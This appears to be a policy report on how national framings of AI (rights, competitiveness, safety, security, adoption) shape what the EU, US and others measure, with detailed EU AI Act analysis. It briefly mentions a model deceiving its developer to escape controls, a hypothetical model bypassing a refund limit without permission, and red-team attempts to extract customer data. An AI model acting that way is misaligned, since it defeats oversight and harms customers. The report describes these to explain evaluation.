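# How a Nation's Framing of AI Shapes Which AI Risks It Measures

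## How a stated problem becomes a measured risk

Governments measure the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. A European Union law will require suppliers of high-risk AI products to show, before sale, that the products meet rules on health, safety and rights. The United States government compares the scores of American and Chinese models and estimates how many months one side trails the other. British officials employ specialists to attack the newest models, and Chinese regulators make companies test and register AI services before the public can use them. Japan's government pays close attention to how many people and firms use AI.

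Each practice goes with a framing, which is the way a government states what the problem of AI is, who is at risk and who should act. Five framings recur. Under a rights framing, AI is a problem when it harms people's legal rights, health or safety. Under a competitiveness framing, AI is a contest between countries and the main risk is falling behind. A safety framing focuses on severe accidents and loss of human control, whether or not anyone intends harm. A security framing focuses on hostile use of AI or threats to the state, which in China include political and ideological threats. Under an adoption framing, the problem is that people and firms use AI too little, and risk matters because it erodes trust. Safety and security are easy to confuse, so ORF Middle East, a policy institute, distinguishes between safety policy, which deals with unintended harm from a system's own workings, and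 security policy, which deals with outsiders who exploit or misuse the system.

### Frames and problems

The idea of framing comes from research on communication and public policy. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In American cold-war news, reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them and recommended American help for the other side. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took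 the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22% took it.

Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, reasons from the remedy back to the problem. If a government offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, it implies that lack of training is what holds them back. Bacchi then asks what this representation takes for granted, where it came from, what it leaves out and what effects it has. The method extends to instruments such as censuses, and so to the statistics that governments publish about AI. Officials who track the share of firms using AI have represented non-use as a problem, whatever they wrote in the preface to their strategy. Better data seldom settle disagreements about what the problem is. Rein and Schon (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, argued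 that some policy disputes resist evidence because each party builds the problem out of facts, values, theories and interests together, and so the parties "disagree about the nature of their disagreements". Braun, in *Between representation and narration*, points out that scholars define frames in much the same way but use the concept differently. Some treat frames as causes of policy, while others treat them as stories, as resources that political actors use, or as ideology. It is much easier to show that a framing and a metric occur together than to show that one produced the other.

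### From harm to number

A stated problem is too vague to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from political science an account of how researchers turn a vague idea into a number. Researchers start with a background concept, the range of meanings people attach to a term. They narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit the definition, and apply the instruments to get measurements. Suppose the concept is text that demeans social groups. The researcher must choose the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then the signs to look for, such as comparing a group to animals. Annotators count these signs in a sample of a system's outputs to get a score. If the list of signs omits slurs, a system that produces slurs can get a perfect score, and people who see only the score won't know.

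A government has to decide more than a laboratory does, because its measurements depend on law and budgets. It must decide what counts as harm, who must look for it, what to test, which instrument to use, what result should trigger action, and whether to publish the result.

How a law defines an AI incident affects what people later monitor, report and investigate, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares several legal definitions. An incident is generally an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, but each law sets its own threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.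 SB 53, California's law on developers of the most capable models, defines a "critical safety incident" as injury following theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, injury from loss of control, or a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Unlawful discrimination by an AI system can therefore qualify in Europe but is not on California's list. California's definition covers the deceptive model even if no one has been hurt, whereas the EU's mostly requires that harm has occurred.

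Someone must then have a duty to look for incidents, or the record depends on journalists and volunteers. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both draw on news articles, so they tend to miss harms that the news doesn't cover. Reporting duties are still patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found that ten of the twenty had no rule of their own for reporting serious AI incidents, though two of the ten, France and Germany, are bound by EU law. A review of 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even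 a firm with a duty to report can report only the incidents it learns about. In a study of cloud services running generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do, and its result holds only for the thing tested. This may be a model, a product built on it, a deployment of that product among real users, a company, or a whole country. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) asks benchmark designers to state plainly that model-level safety is not system-level safety. Safety benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) are often far from real use. Of the 40 core benchmarks covered in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), only five ran in containerised or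 live environments, and none had been validated against data on real incidents. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores countries on matters such as labour protection and the state's own use of AI, and does not directly assess any AI system or company.

Instruments differ in what they can detect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it is easy to repeat and good for ranking models. Its designers also decide what counts as success, and *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) warns that they can build a narrow conception of it into the scores. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that definitions of harm in agent benchmarks are overwhelmingly Western and English-centred, and that no benchmark it reviews systematically tests how judgments of safety vary between cultures or legal systems. In red teaming, experts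 try to attack a system to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They can find flaws that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark, but a team with more time might find more, so the results are harder to compare. An audit checks a product or an organisation against a rule, and an incident report records something that has already gone wrong. A survey is the usual way to learn how many people use AI or trust it.

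A result means little to an official without a criterion to judge it by. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) contrasts two kinds. Applying the European clause on fundamental rights requires mapping every relevant obligation, deciding what would infringe each, and finding signs of infringement in data that developers hold. SB 53 sets clear numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds. EU rules for the financial sector lie in between, with graduated triggers such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage longer than 24 hours. Whichever criterion a government picks, it can still withhold the result. In this report, a measurement gap is a risk that no public body in a jurisdiction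 measures, or one that a public body measures without publishing the results.

### One chatbot, five numbers

Suppose an electricity supplier runs a customer-service chatbot that answers billing questions, looks up accounts and can offer a payment plan to customers who are behind on their bills. The supplier built it on a general-purpose model rented from an AI developer in the same country. The figures below are invented, and no real government holds any of the five framings in such a pure form.

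An official with a rights framing wants to know whether the chatbot unlawfully treats some customers worse than others. The supplier has the duty, because it decides who gets a payment plan, and the test covers the chatbot as customers use it. An auditor writes 1,000 pairs of messages that are identical except for the name, which is typical of the majority population in one message and of a minority in the other. The chatbot offers a plan to 62% of the majority names and 54% of the minority names, a gap of 8 percentage points. Whether the gap crosses the threshold is a legal question, and the supplier may have to explain it to a regulator without the public finding out.

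A competitiveness framing leaves out the customers. A government testing centre runs a set of benchmarks on the underlying model, the country's best, and combines the results into a score of 71. The rival country's first model to reach 71 came out in March, and it is now October. The capability lag, which is the number of months one group of models trails another on a combined test score, is therefore seven months. The threshold is the rival's record, which rises whenever the rival releases a better model. The government has good reason to publish the figure, since it supports requests for funding and arguments about export controls.

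A billing assistant seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so evaluators with a safety framing would also test the underlying model. They give the model the same tools in a simulated company, set a refund limit that gets in the way of its task, and count how often it bypasses the limit without permission. It does so in 6 of 500 runs, or 1.2%. The duty falls on the AI developer, and either the developer or the government sets the threshold beforehand. The supplier may never learn the result.

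A security framing can lead to quite different measurements. When the concern is an attacker, a red team might make 200 attempts to trick the chatbot into revealing another customer's address. If 14 succeed, the attack success rate is 7%. In China, the security framing also covers political content, so testers there would ask the chatbot forbidden questions and count how many it declined.

Finally, a ministry with an adoption framing surveys firms and finds that 24% use AI to serve customers. The firm with the chatbot is counted among them. The ministry publishes the figure every year and compares it with a national target. The survey reflects how the chatbot behaves only if bad experiences have put other firms off using AI.

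All five figures can be true at once, and nobody could calculate any of them from the others. One can also improve while another gets worse. If the supplier installs a filter that ends any conversation it classifies as suspicious, successful attacks might fall from 7% to 2%. But if the filter reacts more often to customers who write in a second language, the gap in payment plans could widen, and officials who see only the security figure would still record an improvement.

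### Shared words in policy documents

Government documents rarely contain a single framing. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, examined 49 AI policy documents issued between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks in the EU and the United States. Ulnicane looked for two frames from older technology policy: technology as a source of growth and competitiveness, and technology as a means of tackling problems such as disease and climate change. Both frames appeared, often side by side. The economic passages included forecasts, such as £140 billion added to the British economy by 2034, and warnings about being left behind. The European Commission, for example, wrote in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train". The societal passages promised help with the United Nations' development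 goals and tended to treat AI as a simple fix for complex problems. Ulnicane had set out to study a controversy between the two frames but found no open one, because the documents mostly did not discuss whether the two aims were compatible.

This kind of omission has no consequence in a strategy paper, but it becomes a choice when an agency with a limited budget decides whether to measure growth or harm. Bacchi's method is useful here because it infers what a policy treats as the problem from the remedy it proposes. Ulnicane's study does not cover such decisions, since it examines the rhetoric of policy documents and not how governments later acted on it. The documents also predate today's chatbots and come from one part of the world.

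Later texts share even more vocabulary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, asked whether "safety" and "risk" mean the same thing in official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They slid a window 15 words wide along the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To rank a term's companions they used normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

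NPMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ) ÷ ( −log p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" scored highest with "health", at 0.52. In the American texts, it scored highest with "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, scored highest with "stability", at 0.24, and was also associated with terms for testing and for filing with the authorities. Guo and Zhang conclude that, under the same name, Europe regulates a product to certify, the United States a system to make reliable, and China an infrastructure that must remain stable.

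The European result is well supported. "Health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety", no doubt largely because EU law repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of a word produces if the window moves one word at a time. On that basis, the 135 windows for "stability" in the Chinese texts would come to about nine uses. Part of the Chinese contrast also comes from translation, since one Chinese word covers the meanings of two English ones. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and they left out Britain and Japan. Their study is reasonable evidence that a shared word does not guarantee a shared meaning, but poor evidence for exactly what the word means in each place, especially the United States.

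American documents suggest that the meaning of safety varies even within one country. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. In the Blueprint, safety meant protection from harms such as discrimination when a system works normally. In the bill, it meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could be safe under either text and unsafe under the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups with different concerns to work together without agreeing on a definition.

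### The institutes after Bletchley

Governments soon built institutions around that loose term. In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Until then governments had relied heavily on developers' own tests. At the summit Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test models for the state, and Japan opened its own in February 2024. At a second summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in a network. People disagreed about the meaning of safety from the start. At the 2023 summit, as Wang recounts, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes in an abusive partner's hands were not "existential" for the woman pictured. The British body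 has since become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its American counterpart, after two changes of name, is now CAISSI.

Some countries have a lead body other than a safety institute. The stated problem in the table is the dominant one in each country's national policy, but every government listed also works on others.

| Jurisdiction | Lead body | Stated problem | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
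| European Union | European Commission's AI Office, with national regulators | AI that harms health, safety or fundamental rights | Conformity checks before sale and reports of serious incidents |
| United States | CAISSI, in the Department of Commerce | Falling behind China | Benchmarks that compare American and Chinese models |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Hostile use of frontier models, and loss of control over them | Expert attack testing and other evaluations of frontier models |
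| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Threats to state security and social stability, alongside the need to develop | Security assessment and filing of AI services |
| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters, in the Cabinet | People and firms using AI too little | Surveys of use |

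## European Union: AI as a threat to rights and product safety

The European Union regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market, encourage the use of trustworthy AI, and ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 1 also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

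The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. It prohibits some practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet a set of requirements. High-risk systems include those in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, border control and policing. Companies that offer chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems face no requirements, and when the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. The Act does not cover military and national security uses.

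### Harm as a legal wrong

Under the rights framing, an AI system does harm if it violates even one person's legal rights. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex, she has suffered discrimination, even if the tool works well for everyone else and she finds a better job a week later. Her case would not meet California's thresholds for casualties and property losses. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC name hiring as a key example of high-risk AI and warn that biased decisions "can deeply ruin lives".

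A woman rejected by a discriminatory hiring tool may never find out that it discriminated against her. She sees only her own result, whereas discrimination usually shows up in a comparison of many applicants, and the employer and its supplier hold those records. Regulators who waited for complaints would miss most cases. This is the best argument for making the supplier test the tool before sale, much as manufacturers of toys and lifts must already show that their products are safe.

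The Commission also argues on economic grounds that people and firms will be slower to use AI they do not trust, and that separate national rules would split the EU's market. Like the strategy papers Ulnicane studied, the Act has both economic and protective aims, and its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market. This has led to disagreement about whom the Act mainly serves. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duties on suppliers primarily help AI products circulate freely across borders, since member states cannot add stricter ones. On this reading, the duty on public bodies to assess a system's effects on rights is different, because states may go beyond it.

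The Act applies one method to both safety harms and rights harms. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, distinguishes AI in regulated products from stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, that mainly threaten rights. An engineer can count how often a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place, but it is less clear what to count to find out whether a system respects equality.

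### What companies must measure

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The article specifies no metrics or thresholds, so the provider chooses both.

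The idea of an acceptable risk comes from product safety, where a manufacturer might accept one minor injury in a million uses. It fits rights less well, because a provider would seem to be deciding how much discrimination to allow. Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 9 concerns the chance of a violation before one occurs, and that a victim can still sue. That is a fair legal answer, but it doesn't give test designers a numerical threshold to test against.

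Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data it uses to train and test the system for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and the provider must set out its assumptions about what the data measure. This last requirement is important for hiring tools, because a company that trains one on managers' past ratings of staff assumes that the ratings measure ability and not the managers' preferences.

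Testing for bias often requires sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally bars companies from using. An exception lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must control access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to companies that offer other AI systems. The new article creates no obligation to look for bias.

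Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected inputs, and cybersecurity means resisting attempts to manipulate the system. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics and results in the instructions for use. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for the most capable general-purpose models.

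The fourth duty, in Article 27, requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups could suffer, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment does not require a test or produce a score. Deployers then notify the national authority that supervises the market.

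The duty is also limited to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and, as Recital 96 explains, certain other deployers such as banks and insurers. A public hospital that screens job applicants with AI would have to make an assessment, but an ordinary supermarket chain using the same tool would not. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to their existing data protection assessment where it already covers the same matters.

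Outsiders will check little of this before sale. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, EU law currently requires assessment by an independent certified body only for biometric ones. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own product. Authorities can inspect the tool's documentation, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it from those authorities.

### A hiring tool without a pass mark

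Suppose a company plans to sell a tool that reads CVs and selects candidates for interview. It tests the tool on 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. The selection rates are

men: 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60

women: 42 ÷ 100 = 0.42

ratio: 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

A hiring tool that selects women for interviews at 70% of the men's rate falls below the four-fifths level that American agencies use as a rule of thumb. Article 10 of the AI Act refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits but does not state what ratio would be evidence of it, and EU equality law has no general cut-off either. Under that law, a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court can decide this for one employer and one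 job after hearing the evidence, but the tool's supplier has to judge it in advance for many employers and many jobs.

The number of people tested also affects the answer. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap of 18 percentage points or more would appear by chance in about one test in 90. With 50 men and 50 women and the same selection rates, that rises to about one in 14. A supplier that tests fewer people can therefore more easily attribute a gap to chance. Article 9 requires the supplier to set a probabilistic threshold beforehand but lets it choose how strict that threshold is.

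The supplier must also decide what equal treatment means. The European technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) covers several competing measures. To apply most of them, the supplier has to know which applicants were qualified. Suppose 70 of the men and 50 of the women were qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: share of all applicants selected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | No |
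| Equality of opportunity: share of qualified applicants selected | 56 of 70 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | Yes |
| Predictive equality: share of unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 30 (13%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | No |
| Accuracy: share of all applicants judged correctly | 82 of 100 (82%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | No |

The supplier can truthfully report that a qualified woman is as likely to get an interview as a qualified man. A critic can reply that women are still much less likely to be selected, and that the result depends on who decided that only 50 of them were qualified. If past managers did, and they underrated women, the tool would repeat their bias and still satisfy equality of opportunity. The supplier might declare an overall accuracy of 85% under Article 15, but customers could not detect the problem from that figure. Separate accuracy figures for each sex would even make the tool appear to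 work better for women.

Slightly improving the tool would not satisfy every measure. To select 60 women, including 40 of the 50 who are qualified, the tool would have to select 20 of the 50 unqualified women, compared with 4 of the 30 unqualified men. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and the Act currently leaves that decision to the supplier.

### The unfinished standards

European legislators meant technical standards to supply much of this detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requested them in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities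 and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft.

Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has approved one and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A regulator that objects has to show what is wrong. A finished set of standards would give the seller of the hiring tool an agreed testing procedure and some protection if its choice of measure were later questioned.

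The set of harmonised standards for the Act is incomplete. The first took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. The German standards body DIN was collecting public comments on the draft risk management standard until 11 November 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the standard on bias, begun in November 2024, was still a draft in November 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the standards for logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

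Finished standards might still not tell the supplier whether 0.70 is good enough. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope published by the British standards body BSI in *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The scope of the bias standard includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by their own specification of the system, although a legal right does not depend on what the seller wanted. *Standardised bias* attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that bias and fairness are highly contested concepts even among technical experts, which makes consensus hard to reach. The standards will probably make tests more alike and easier to inspect, but courts will still decide whether a particular gap is lawful.

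Some people also doubt that a standards committee should settle such questions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process for making AI standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable. Pressure to finish the standards has made such a process harder to maintain. *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that Commission officials stressed the urgency of the long-overdue standards at a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. A month earlier, CEN and CENELEC had announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, with comments held over for the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The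 law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It concludes that the European model gives rights a clear legal basis but depends on finished standards and capable institutions to work.

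### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can draft a cover letter, write software or answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot test it for one intended purpose in the way Article 9 assumes. The Act has separate rules for these models. All developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

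The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 calculations a second would pass the threshold in about 12 days. The amount of computing is easy to check, and developers can predict it before training starts. But better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model on other grounds, such as how autonomously it works or what tools it can use.

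Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, try to attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can do this. The Code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

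- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code's methods include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's ability to do something, such as make a weapon, by comparing how a group with the model and a group without it perform the same task. Developers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, since a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is, and in most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Developers then define levels of risk in measurable terms and justify which ones they accept. Here too the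 company sets its own threshold, although the Commission can challenge it.

These measurements reflect a safety or security framing. Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final list does not, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Developers must consider rights when they look for risks beyond the four listed, but a developer could test for all four and never check whether its model prefers male applicants. That check falls to a company that builds a hiring tool on the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the builder will get, so the quality of the check may depend on how well the builder negotiates.

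### Why the rights measurements arrive last

The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the Parliament and Council postponed both through the Omnibus. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

| Date | What starts to apply |
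|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and impact assessments |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

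The Commission can now demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including tests of AI agents. Suppliers of hiring tools do not have to examine their data for bias under the Act until 16 months after the Commission gained the power to investigate whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

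The Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because standards, official guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready in time. They argue that without these, companies would face much higher costs and the rules might not take effect properly. The Commission had proposed tying the date to when the standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems. The legislators instead fixed the date at that limit, December 2027, which gives companies more certainty but means the duties will apply even if the bias standard does not exist by then.

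Civil-society groups, including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), opposed the delay. They argued that employers, police forces and welfare offices already use AI to make decisions about people, who would go without the promised safeguards for longer. They also objected that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared. Equality and data protection law still apply during the delay, and a victim of discrimination can still go to court. But those laws depend heavily on someone noticing the problem, and the delayed duties would have made companies look for it.

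The rules on existing products strengthen this objection. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date need not comply unless the design changes significantly, and it can keep selling copies of the same model. A hiring tool that reached the market in November 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design did not change, although companies that supply public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier with doubts about its ratio of 0.70 therefore has a reason to launch early.

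The Omnibus also reduced some product-safety measurements. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

The same law, however, added a protection for individual rights that took effect within five months. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without serious modification, if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

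Providers will have to test whether users can repeatedly produce such images, even though the ban sets no pass mark. Their safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. Testers might have to generate illegal images, so the legislators specified that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming where national law allows it.

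The ban suggests that the EU can enforce rights before the standards are ready. It may also show why some rights get measured sooner than others. An evaluator can recognise a forbidden image immediately, but can find the hiring tool's fault only after reviewing hundreds of decisions and debating what counts as fair.

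## United States: AI as a contest with China

While the European Union was writing rules for companies that sell AI, the United States government came to describe AI mainly as a race between countries. The cover of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the words "Winning the Race". In a quotation at the front, President Donald Trump calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The main rival is China, and the federal government's best-known AI measurements compare Chinese models with American ones.

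### The argument for winning

In that quotation, Trump argues that breakthroughs in AI could change the global balance of power and create whole industries, and that competitors are already racing to exploit them. If so, a rule that slows American developers reduces the country's security as well as its income. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, Trump attributes the American lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of the Biden administration's AI policies among the president's achievements.

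The framing also has a protective side. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, argues that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Firms around the world tend to build on good, cheap models, so security flaws and political censorship in a leading country's models spread with them. A defender of the framing can therefore argue that winning protects people, since a customer who cannot get a good American model will use a Chinese one. That argument works only if American models are safer and better, which a laboratory can test. The government has given much of that testing to a small centre in the Commerce Department.

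### One testing centre, three names

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement methods and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order on AI. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive quoted Lutnick as saying that, for too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity,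 biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also look for malign foreign influence through rivals' AI systems.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, called it a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing, with support from both parties.

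The centre's later work supports part of each view. Testing continued. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The department had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. But the Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the three reports described below all evaluate Chinese models, with American models as the standard of comparison. The centre tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, and the public may never see the scores.

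The centre is small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April 2026. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months, giving no public reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

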